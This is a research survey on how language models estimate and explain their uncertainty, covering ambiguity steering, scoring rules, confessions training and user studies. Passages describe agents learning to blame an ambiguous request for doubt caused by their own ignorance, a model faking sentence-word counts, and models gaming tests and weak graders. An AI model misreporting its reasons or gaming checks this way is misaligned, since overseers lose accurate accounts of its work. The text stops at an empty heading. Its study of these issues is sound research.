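Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, focused on one source of uncertainty, ambiguity. They paired ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites and averaged the difference in the model's internal states across the pairs. They did this separately for four types of ambiguity, including words with two meanings and sentences with two possible structures.

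They then asked models whether a sentence was ambiguous and measured how far the direction shifted the answer:

ψ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The effect of a direction is ψ after adding it minus ψ after subtracting it. Nikas and colleagues reasoned that if the direction concerns ambiguity, its effect should be larger for ambiguous sentences than for their clear versions. They found this difference, but it was weak.

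Treating such a direction as a diagnosis is a problem because adding it can make the model report ambiguity that isn't in the question. When asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, the model originally wrote that there was no ambiguity. After the researchers added the ambiguity direction, it wrote that the phrasing could be slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, even though the word "current" makes clear which one is meant.

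Nikas and colleagues also used the ambiguity directions in training. Their method, DART, penalises changes to the model's internal state that fall outside these directions. On a set of open questions, many of them ambiguous, it reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.3 (70B) from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of this reduction, reaching 0.127, as did DART with random directions, which reached 0.136. Using the ambiguity directions reduced the error a little further, but the answers were slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

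The researchers warn that they may not have found a representation of ambiguity itself, and they did not compare their directions with ones for uncertainty or difficulty. Ambiguous sentences are often harder as well, so a direction for difficulty could produce some of the same results. Neither this study nor the one by Braun and colleagues shows that the source assigned to a direction actually causes the model's doubt. Researchers would have to remove that source, for instance by clarifying the request, and check that the doubt goes away.

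### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliarity needs a separate test because a model can be confident and consistent about something unlike its training data. Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs with an equal number corrupted badly enough to cut accuracy by 27%. They measured how often the uncertainty estimate was higher for a corrupted photograph than for an ordinary one.

The best method measured how far an image's internal representation lay from those of the training images (*Mahalanobis distance*). This distance had no correlation with human disagreement about what a photograph showed, so it could flag unfamiliar images without also flagging ambiguous ones. Its correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary image classifier was only 0.15.

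However, the method had an advantage because it had trained on corruptions of the same severity. When the researchers made the corruptions one level more severe, its lead disappeared. Another method based on a similar idea had the worst result, 0.675. Disagreement between models, which is supposed to represent epistemic uncertainty, was often not the best signal either. An engineer can't train a detector on a kind of database no one has seen yet, so a detector's good result on a known kind of unfamiliarity is weak evidence that it will catch the next kind.

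The sources are even harder to tell apart in language models, because few people outside the developer know what was in the training data. Ou and colleagues list several methods for judging the input from a model's internal states, but customers of a closed commercial model can't see those states. The company with the databases may do better to count how many similar databases the agent has handled, which doesn't depend on the model's self-assessment. A hospital could likewise count similar patients.

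### Finding the doubtful step

To isolate the uncertainty that comes from a model's reasoning, an evaluator would have to give the model every fact it needs, resolve every ambiguity, and run it repeatedly to see whether its conclusions still varied. This test can reveal unstable reasoning, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. If Taparia and colleagues graded the answers correctly, their weak GSM8K results suggest that variation in the final answer is a poor guide to such mistakes.

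Other methods examine the reasoning itself. Ou and colleagues list four, all of which compare several outputs. Another method, TokUR, makes small changes to the model's weights and measures how uncertain the model is about each word. Unlike a score for the whole answer, such methods could show a reviewer which step to check.

Some uncertainty measures mostly detect the length of an answer. Models tend to write more when they are wrong, and Braun and colleagues found that the number of words and symbols alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.686. When they compared only answers of similar length, this fell to 0.524, close to chance. TokUR's AUROC fell from 0.696 to 0.602, while that of their own measure fell only from 0.711 to 0.693. Length also doesn't reveal the source of the uncertainty, since a model may write at length because it keeps losing track of its reasoning or because it is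 looking for a fact it can't find.

The word-by-word scores of Braun and colleagues show where in the reasoning a doubt appears. For the deletion, the scores might rise at the sentence about which monthly reports use the table, and a colleague could recheck that dependency first. However, because none of the four categories is "possible reasoning error", the method can help the colleague decide where to look but can't distinguish a bad inference from a missing fact.

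### From scores to labels

The language-model studies mostly measure how well a score predicts wrong answers, but the engineer needs to know how often a label names the right source. A score can be good at one task and bad at the other, so the scores in the *Anatomy of Uncertainty* table can't be compared directly with the 71% the engineer needs.

One can still work out how good a score would have to be. Suppose it tends to be higher for missing facts than for reasoning doubts, that both kinds are equally common, and that the scores for each follow a bell curve of the same width. The best label then comes from splitting the scores halfway between the two averages:

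| Use of the label | Accuracy needed | AUROC needed between the two sources |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the check that the label names | 71% | 0.79 |
| Run that check first, then the other if necessary | 75% | 0.83 |
| Skip the cheap question after a "reasoning doubt" label | 86% | 0.93 |

Under the same assumptions, the weakest detector of corrupted photographs, which scored 0.675, would label about 63% of them correctly. Its task was easier than telling two kinds of doubt apart in an agent's reasoning.

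A developer could measure how accurately an agent labels the sources of its uncertainty by introducing those sources deliberately. In jobs that the agent normally does well, the developer would hide a log, make a table's name vague or lengthen the chain of dependencies. If the agent correctly attributes its uncertainty to a missing log, its confidence should recover when the developer restores the log, but not when the developer only makes the table name clearer.

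With 200 planted cases, a measured accuracy of 78% would have a margin of error of about six points, just enough to show that the labels beat 71%. Real proposals would probably be harder to label, because one proposal can have a missing fact, a vague request and a shaky inference at once.

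## Can a model be trusted to say why it is unsure?

Suppose the engineer asks the agent why it was only 70% confident in the deletion, and the agent replies that the request was ambiguous. A developer can plant known problems in test jobs and measure how often such replies are right. But this request has no planted problem to check the reply against, so the engineer has to decide how far to believe the agent's explanation.

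### How the account can go wrong

The agent may not have access to the cause of its doubt. The 70% comes from billions of calculations, and nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the explanation it writes afterwards draws on the calculations that determined the number. It can still write a fluent explanation, much as it could for a number that another system produced.

The agent may instead have access to the cause of its uncertainty but describe it wrongly. Its internal state might represent two matching tables while its reply mentions a missing query log, because people who write about deletions often mention logs. A similar gap appeared in the reasoning models that internally recognized which problems were unsolvable but often failed to decline them.

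Training can also reward an agent for giving a convenient reason for its doubt instead of the true one. Suppose an agent is unsure because it doesn't understand the database. Human raters give it 0.6 if it admits this, 0.9 if it blames an ambiguous request, since the user then seems to be at fault, and 0 if they catch it inventing the ambiguity. If they catch it with probability *c*, blaming the request scores 0.9(1 − *c*) on average, which is more than 0.6 whenever *c* is below one third. Raters will probably catch it less often than that, because almost any request can be read in more than one way.

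The agent need not intend to deceive, because training makes high-scoring wording more common. The engineer who believes the reply asks the requester, who confirms the table. The engineer then approves a deletion that the agent understands no better than before.

When the source of uncertainty in a test case has been planted, an agent's mistakes can help a developer work out which problem it has. If its labels match the planted source no more often than chance, it probably lacks access to the source of its uncertainty. If a classifier trained on its internal activations names the source correctly when the reply doesn't, the agent has the information but describes it wrongly. If the agent often labels its own ignorance as ambiguity but rarely makes the opposite mistake, the developer should look at what the training rewarded.

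### Why outcomes can't grade a reason

The engineer eventually learns whether the deletion was right, so a developer can score the 70% estimate. But the developer has no record to confirm that the doubt came from the request rather than from a missing log. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the agent reports only how unsure it is about the probability itself.

The agent from earlier estimated that its chance of being right was equally likely to be 90% or 50%, depending on the kind of database. An honest report would give both figures as a *second-order* prediction, which is a probability distribution over probabilities. The agent could instead hide its uncertainty about the database and report that the chance is definitely 70%.

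Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examined a popular way of training such predictions, which averages an ordinary score over all the probabilities in the report. With the Brier score, where lower is better, the two reports compare as follows:

| Report | Score if the deletion is right | Score if it is wrong | Expected score |
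|---|---|---|---|
| "Equally likely to be 90% or 50%" | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| "Exactly 70%" | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The agent does better by pretending to be certain of the 70%. In a coin example from Bengs and colleagues, the learner gets the best score after any number of tosses by claiming full certainty that the chance of heads equals the share of heads so far. After one head and one tail, it would claim to know that the coin is fair.

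Developers tried to prevent false certainty by penalizing reports that are too narrow. But if the penalty is too small, the false certainty remains, and if it is too large, the agent reports more doubt than it has.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same researchers asked whether some cleverer score would work, and concluded that there seems to be none. A short calculation shows why. Whatever the agent reports, it will get some score *a* if the deletion is right and some score *b* if it is wrong. If its belief averages 70%, it expects

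0.7*a* + 0.3*b*

This formula uses only the average. An agent torn between 90% and 50% therefore expects the same score from any given report as an agent with solid grounds for 70%. The same report is best for both, so at least one of them has no reason to tell the truth.

The researchers say "seems" because the conditions of their theorem don't cover every possible score. Part of the theorem, taken literally, is also too strong. It rules out a score that applies the Brier formula to the average probability, although an honest agent loses nothing under that score. But that score ignores the spread, so it gives the agent no reason to report the spread honestly either, and the practical conclusion stands.

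The same problem applies to stated reasons. Whether the agent writes "missing log" or "ambiguous request" doesn't affect whether the deletion turns out to be right, so a score based only on that outcome can't reward the true label over a false one.

### Asking for two answers

The calculation above assumes a single outcome for each question. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) showed that it no longer applies when there are two answers to the same question.

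Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that "the old orders table" means the table nobody has written to since March. The developer asks two engineers, separately, which table they think it means. If the phrase is truly ambiguous, each engineer has a 70% chance of picking the March table, whatever the other picks. If instead everyone at the company except the agent knows what the phrase means, the two engineers always agree, and in 70% of such cases they agree on the March table.

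| | Both pick the March table | They differ | Both pick the other table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase is ambiguous | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Only the agent doesn't know | 70% | 0% | 30% |

One engineer's answers would split 70–30 in either case. The pairs look quite different because the chance that both pick the March table is the average of *p*², which depends on both the average of *p* and how widely *p* varies.

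Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second after seeing the first. They call this letting the model "cheat". A student who knows the material gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's paper, so the amount a model gains from looking measures what it didn't know. If *p* is the model's probability for an answer, and *p*′ is its probability for the same answer after seeing one person give it, the measure is

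*V* = *p*(*p*′ − *p*)

When the phrase is ambiguous, the first engineer's choice doesn't help predict the second's, so *p*′ is still 0.7 and *V* is 0. When only the agent doesn't know what the phrase means, *p*′ is 1 and *V* is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This equals the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 70% probability, so all of the uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance. If the engineers differed in 21% of cases, *p*′ would be 0.85 and *V* would be 0.105, half of the total.

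Ordinary training can teach a model to predict pairs, because the developer observes them and can grade the predictions with a proper scoring rule. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, it also correctly reports how far the true probabilities vary around its estimate. On photographs labelled by many people, the method's estimates were better calibrated than those of several established methods. In small artificial language and navigation tasks, it also detected false statements and unsafe moves.

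Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extended the idea from two answers to any number. Each extra answer gives more information about the shape of the distribution, but two are enough to split the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Their guarantee needs no assumptions about the data. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) continues this work and illustrates it with the drawing that people can see as either a vase or two faces. A classifier should give a probability of 50% for a set of such drawings, and also for a mixture of clear vases and clear faces that it hasn't learned to tell apart, but the uncertainty comes from what the classifier hasn't learned only in the mixture.

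Unlike the ensembles of models, this approach handles the missing query log. Two engineers who can both read the log will agree, so the pair method correctly counts the missing log as something the agent didn't know.

Knowing how much of the uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance doesn't tell the engineer what to do next, because a missing log, an unfamiliar database and a misread dependency all count as ignorance. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the cases that receive the same prediction, and an individual case may be quite different. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that some questions have only one answer to collect, such as how a patient's health turns out. Whether a deletion was right is often a question of this kind. If a developer does collect two opinions, but from people who share a mistake, they will agree on it and the agent will learn it as fact.

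### Testing a stated reason by intervention

The engineer can also treat the agent's reason as a prediction, as a developer does with planted cases. If the stated reason is a missing log, supplying the log should change the agent's probability, but confirming the table's name should not. If the stated reason is an ambiguous request and the requester names the other table, the agent should change the deletion it proposes.

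Seeing the log should sometimes lower the agent's confidence. If the 70% was calibrated and the log settles the matter, the log will support about seven in ten of these proposals and count against the other three. The agent's probability should rise to nearly 100% in the first group and fall to nearly zero in the second, so its average should stay at about 70%. An agent whose confidence rises every time somebody supplies a document is responding to being given a document, not to its contents. The engineer can check for this by sometimes supplying a log for an unrelated table.

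Developers could build the test into training. The agent states a probability, names the check it most needs, sees the result and states a second probability. The developer later scores both probabilities against the outcome. If the agent starts at 70%, its expected second Brier score is 0 if it names a check that settles the question and 0.21 if it names a useless one. Pretending that the useless check helped, by jumping from 70% to 100%, worsens the expected score to 0.30. The agent thus has a reason to name the check that would help. This incentive is possible despite the result by Bengs and colleagues because the check provides a second observation. The developer would have to penalize each check, or the agent would always ask for the most thorough one.

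Occasional tests would also remove the incentive to blame the request. Under the raters' scores from earlier, inventing an ambiguity raised an agent's score unless raters caught at least one in three. If an agent that fails the test gets −5 instead of 0, the average score for blaming the request is 0.9(1 − *c*) − 5*c*, which falls below 0.6 once *c* exceeds about 5%. A developer with a reliable test would need to check about one claim in twenty.

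The test identifies what would resolve the agent's doubt, which may not be what caused it. A complete query log might settle the matter by showing that nothing reads the table, even if the doubt began with a misread dependency. This matters less to the engineer than to a researcher, because the engineer mainly wants to know which check to run. When a proposal has two problems, fixing only one may change little. Some sources of doubt are also hard to remove. For example, sending the agent a message can't make it familiar with a database.

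### What tests of models' own accounts have found

A method called CLUE comes close to this kind of test. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, designed it for a model that reads a claim with two pieces of evidence and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or do neither. The entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts measures its uncertainty. CLUE then looks for the cause in four steps:

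1. It finds the part of the model's attention mechanism that most affects the verdict, and uses it to pick out pairs of phrases that the model linked across the texts.
2. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. The three most important pairs go into the prompt, and the model explains how they affect its confidence.
4. In one version, CLUE also steers the model's attention towards those phrases while it writes.

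To test whether the explanations were faithful, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the texts. Some of these changed the model's uncertainty a lot and others hardly at all. A faithful explanation should mention the influential words more often. When the researchers prompted three open models to explain their uncertainty, the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, between −0.03 and −0.13, so the models were slightly more likely to mention the less influential words. With CLUE, the best correlation was 0.102.

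The improvement is real, but a correlation of 0.102 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Random adjectives are a noisy test, and a good explanation might leave out a word that mattered a little. The models were also fairly small and dated from 2024. Even so, unaided explanations did worse than chance, and they improved when the researchers measured what the model had attended to and gave it that information. The explanations still included at most 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE had supplied.

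#### Training a model to flag its doubts

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue that developers should train models to signal doubt in their output instead of leaving others to infer it. One of the two signals they tried is a confidence score after the answer, trained with a reward that is algebraically the same as RLCR's. This training cut calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 without reducing accuracy. Before training, the model's internal state indicated high confidence for right and wrong answers alike. After training, it differed between them, although the rest of the model's internal representation had changed little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had some information about its own reliability and wasn't expressing it. If so, the model had access to at least the amount of its doubt but described it poorly.

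The other signal is a marker that the model writes in the middle of its reasoning. Its instructions are to use the marker when it is uncertain about a fact and needs more information, so the marker in effect labels missing information. The reward for a right answer was 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer was −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is 3.5*p* with the marker and 7*p* − 2 without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%.

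So the reward teaches the model to write "I need a fact" whenever it is less than 57% sure, whatever the reason. A model that had all the facts but was unsure of its arithmetic would get the same reward for asking for information as one that lacked a fact. The marker is still useful as a warning. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with it rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. It also appears early enough to look something up. But although its wording suggests a source for the uncertainty, it is a single-number report that shows only whether the model's confidence is below a threshold.

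#### Whether hedging words keep their meaning

A structured report relies on words. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a hedging phrase such as "perhaps" reflects the same level of confidence each time a model uses it, even if people use the phrase differently. For every hedged sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. The average share across all of a model's sentences with "perhaps" is the confidence that the word stands for in that model.

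Across 13 models and 11 datasets, a phrase such as "I think" predicted the model's confidence with an average error of between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset. On a different dataset, the error was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who learned from trivia questions what GPT-5 means by "I think" could badly misjudge the phrase in a medical answer.

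Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same confidence, so a reader could learn little from them. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B, a large open model, fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

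The study covers how much doubt a phrase expresses, not where the doubt comes from. Phrases that name the source of doubt may have steadier meanings, since "I haven't seen the query log" is more definite than "perhaps". A developer would have to test that separately.

### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write something close to a structured report after its answer. On request, the model lists every instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgment calls it met. A second model grades this confession only for honesty, and the grade does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task can admit it without losing any of that reward.

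In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that it couldn't be sure of counting correctly and would have to approximate. Its answer hid this source of doubt by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. Its confession revealed part of it by admitting that the counts were wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those with no violation, so the chance that a given violation goes unconfessed is higher. That chance would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases.

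*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model shouldn't also learn to deceive the grader that scores its confessions. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. It may also have a 50% chance of getting away with a false confession. But a model that cheated can point to the line of code where it did so, which will convince the grader more than half the time, so an honest confession earns more. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool it in the answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

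The argument is persuasive for cheating, which leaves evidence, but much weaker for the list of uncertainties. An agent that is unsure because it doesn't understand a database has no line of code to point to, but it can support a claim that the request was ambiguous by quoting the request and offering a second reading. A false explanation may therefore be easier to support than the true one. The grader also rewards the list for its coverage, which could encourage the model to name every possible doubt. The accuracy figures cover admissions of bad behaviour, and don't show whether the listed uncertainties were the ones that affected the answer.

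Almost all of the missed confessions happened because the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring to a developer who fears deliberate deception, but less so to an engineer, because unnoticed ambiguities and mistakes are among the things an uncertainty report should reveal.

Barak and colleagues also ask whether a model's confessions about its own transcripts are more accurate than its confessions about another model's. A model that confesses right after answering can still draw on the internal calculations behind the answer, which an outside reader of the transcript can't. The same comparison would work for a model's reasons for being unsure. A developer could have the agent explain its doubt about a deletion, and have a second model of equal ability guess the reason from the transcript alone. If the second model is right as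 often as the agent, the agent's account contains no inside knowledge, and the engineer should read it as an outsider's opinion.

Confessions have not replaced reading a model's reasoning. Barak and colleagues found that a monitoring system often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning text, though some of their tests looked for the influence of hints and biases and were poorly suited to confessions. A confession answers a fixed set of questions, so it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

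### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, has long covered uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces the default behaviours from an early version, which include "Express uncertainty" and, separately, asking clarifying questions when necessary.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

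A model that blames the request for a doubt caused by its own ignorance would break this rule even if its 70% were perfectly calibrated, because it would be misstating what it knows. The rule therefore covers the source of a doubt as well as its size. But a rule affects behaviour only as far as training can enforce it, and a grader who sees only the conversation can't tell a true reason from one that is merely plausible. Explaining a doubt with several possible causes is a difficult case. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version of the spec similar to the old in practice and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

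### Relying on outside measurements

An overseer could disregard what the model writes about itself and look instead at how often repeated runs agree, how many similar databases the agent has handled and how its past proposals turned out. None of these depends on the agent's self-knowledge, and training the agent to write better explanations can't distort them. The results from CLUE support this approach, because the explanations became faithful only when they started from a measurement. So does the fact that confessions fail mostly because the model is confused, since a confused model can't report its confusion.

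Measurements taken from outside a model are poor at identifying the sources of its uncertainty, and customers of closed systems can't use the more promising signals from inside it. If an agent writes "I haven't seen whether the finance team's quarterly report uses this table", it may be misstating why it said 70%, but it gives the engineer something specific to check, which a score can't do.

The engineer can test the agent's explanation as a hypothesis without having to trust it. Asking the finance team is easy. If their answer changes the agent's probability and the outcome supports the new figure, the engineer records a success for the label "missing information". If the probability stays at 70%, the engineer records a failure and has the dependencies rechecked. Until the record shows that the labels are right more than about 75% of the time, the engineer should keep running the easiest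 check first, whatever cause the agent names.

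## Do people decide better with structured reports?

An engineer who tests the agent's explanations will learn over time which ones to believe. But the explanations are useless if the engineer would make the same decisions without them, and harmful if they lead the engineer to approve more bad deletions. Several recent experiments gave people different kinds of uncertainty reports and recorded what they did next.

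### What counts as a better decision

An overseer can improve by accepting more right outputs, by rejecting more wrong ones and by checking where a check is worth its price. The first two fit into one sum. If 70% of the agent's proposals are right, and the engineer approves a share *a* of the right ones and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the average payoff is

0.7 × 10*a* − 0.3 × 30*b* = 7*a* − 9*b*

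An engineer who could tell the two kinds apart perfectly would get a payoff of 7. If a report only makes the engineer more cautious in general, so that they refuse ten percentage points more of both kinds, the payoff rises by just 0.2.

The sum doesn't include trust or satisfaction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, also treats trust as a subjective measure, separate from objective ones such as accuracy and how often people follow wrong advice. Subjective measures can rise when objective ones don't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation of it. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy barely changed, at 48.8%,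 but the students' confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

The largest experiment in this area, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), measured only people's impressions. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots included a confidence label or percentage, some had icons for sources, and some combined the icons with a sentence about how widely the sources agreed. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

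People rated the high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate than the low-confidence ones, at 3.77 against 3.62 out of 5. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, so an arbitrary confidence label affected their ratings as much as a real error did. None of the four displays that included confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Trust also differed slightly between displays, but the differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

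### Explanations and accuracy

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 people online to check eight claims each. For every claim, participants saw an AI's verdict (true or false) and a certainty figure, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose either to use the verdict or to "do more research". One group got only the verdict, the certainty figure and the documents. A second group also got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of the uncertainty, which used the CLUE method to point out where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted.

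| What participants saw | Used right advice | Used wrong advice | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| The same, with the verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| The same, with the uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the advice (*p* = 0.164). The group that was given an explanation of the uncertainty used wrong advice least often, but also used right advice least often, which looks more like mild caution than better judgment. At the engineer's stakes, the three groups would earn between 1.8 and 2.1. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small benefit.

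The explanations weren't very good, either. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was used to build it. The uncertainty explanation cited a headline denying this as a reason to be more certain that the claim was false, then cited a fragment of the same headline, without the denial, as a reason to be less certain. One participant called some of the explanations contradictory and confusing.

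In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) varied how finely they broke down an AI's uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were right. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a map of the arguments for and against the answer with a score for each, and a fourth saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. All four groups could follow links in the answer or search the web.

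| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly. With shaded words, people agreed with the AI more often overall (73.0% of the time, against 67.4% with no uncertainty shown), and they did so both when its answers were right and when they were wrong.

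The red words in this experiment show readers where in the answer the model was uncertain, but not why. The model may have lacked a fact, the question may have been vague, or several words may have fit equally well. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about reports that label uncertainty as missing information or input ambiguity.

Both experiments also gave people a weak signal of whether the AI was right. Warren and colleagues balanced their eight claims so that the AI was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. People used high-certainty verdicts more often than low-certainty ones (62.6% against 46.5%), which is sensible in general but could not help them here. Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's scores without correcting them, and warn that such scores are often overconfident. The results therefore show that explaining or subdividing a weak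 signal doesn't make it useful, but they leave open what people would do with a good one.

### Randomness and ignorance

Two other groups of researchers divided the uncertainty by source, though only into the two textbook kinds, randomness in the data and limits of the model's knowledge. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Participants relied on the AI less when it reported either kind of uncertainty than when it reported none, and randomness in the data lowered their reliance more. Their satisfaction with the system rose modestly. An earlier account of the work, *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), adds that people trusted the AI more when it reported low uncertainty than when it gave a prediction alone.

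Relying less on the AI because of randomness is probably a mistake in this task. Suppose a customer's cost next year is an expected amount plus luck, such as whether they break a leg. The AI's error about the expected amount has variance *A*, the participant's own error has variance *P*, and luck has variance *L*. If the errors are independent and unbiased, and the participant gives the AI's estimate a weight *w* and their own a weight of 1 − *w*, the expected squared error is

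*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*P* + *L*

The best weight is *P*/(*A* + *P*), which doesn't depend on luck. If the AI is typically off by $1,000 and the participant by $2,000, the AI's estimate should get a weight of 0.8. If the AI knows little about customers of this kind and is typically off by $2,000 too, the weight should fall to 0.5. But if the costs become more random, the weight should stay at 0.8, because the participant can't foresee random events such as a broken leg either. The participants' reactions were the opposite, assuming that they saw comparable amounts of the two kinds of uncertainty. They may have taken "randomness in the data" to mean that the data were bad.

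Randomness matters more when the choice is whether to act, because a deletion is equally risky whether the doubt comes from chance or from ignorance. The right response to a source of doubt depends on the person's other options, and they can't work out what to do next from the label "randomness" or "limited knowledge".

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task with house prices. It gives the example of an aunt who sells rural homes and can offer only a wide price range for a luxury home in the city. She may be unsure because she doesn't know such homes, or because their prices vary a lot. One experiment attributed the AI's uncertainty to one of these causes, and a second showed how much uncertainty came from each.

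The AI vendor OwnYourAI summarises what appears to be the second experiment. Splitting the uncertainty made no significant difference to the weight people gave the advice, which averaged 0.48 and 0.45 in the two conditions (*p* = 0.315). In an exploratory analysis, people rejected highly uncertain advice more often when they saw the uncertainty split. The vendor describes this as more critical evaluation, but it would be an improvement only if the advice people rejected was worse than the advice they kept.

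### Explanations against a bare probability

Cohen and colleagues directly compared explanations with sets of probabilities. In one experiment, 100 students solved ten visual puzzles, in five groups of 20. In another, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, in four groups of 20. Students who had an AI's help got correct answers from it on six of the ten questions. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model, or a probability for every option. An error counted as corrected only if the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

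| Added to the AI's answer | Puzzles: accepted right answers | Puzzles: corrected errors | Logic: accepted right answers | Logic: corrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, students shown probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as students shown explanations. But neither error correction (*p* = 0.055) nor accuracy differed significantly across the groups with an AI. The two groups also faced different mistakes, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving network.

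On the logic questions the order reversed. Students with explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 47.0% for students with probabilities and 60% for the AI itself. This was a weak test of probabilities, because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. The evidence is stronger for accuracy than for error correction. The paper reports identical test statistics for the two, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

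These explanations gave arguments for the answer but no reasons for the model's uncertainty. Even so, the reversal suggests that prose is more useful when readers can check it. They can compare each step of an argument about a logic question with the question's wording, but it is harder to compare a verbal description of a visual pattern with the picture. By the same reasoning, an engineer would gain more from "no monthly report reads this table, according to the dependency file" than from "the dependencies are complex", because the engineer can check only the first against the file.

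The puzzles also produced a result that favours the single number. Cohen and colleagues calculated how students would have scored under a fixed rule that took the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough above the second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers calculated this afterwards from those students' answers, so it needs a fresh test. If it holds up, some overseers would do better to apply a fixed threshold to the number than to interpret it case by case.

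### Doubt about which object the user meant

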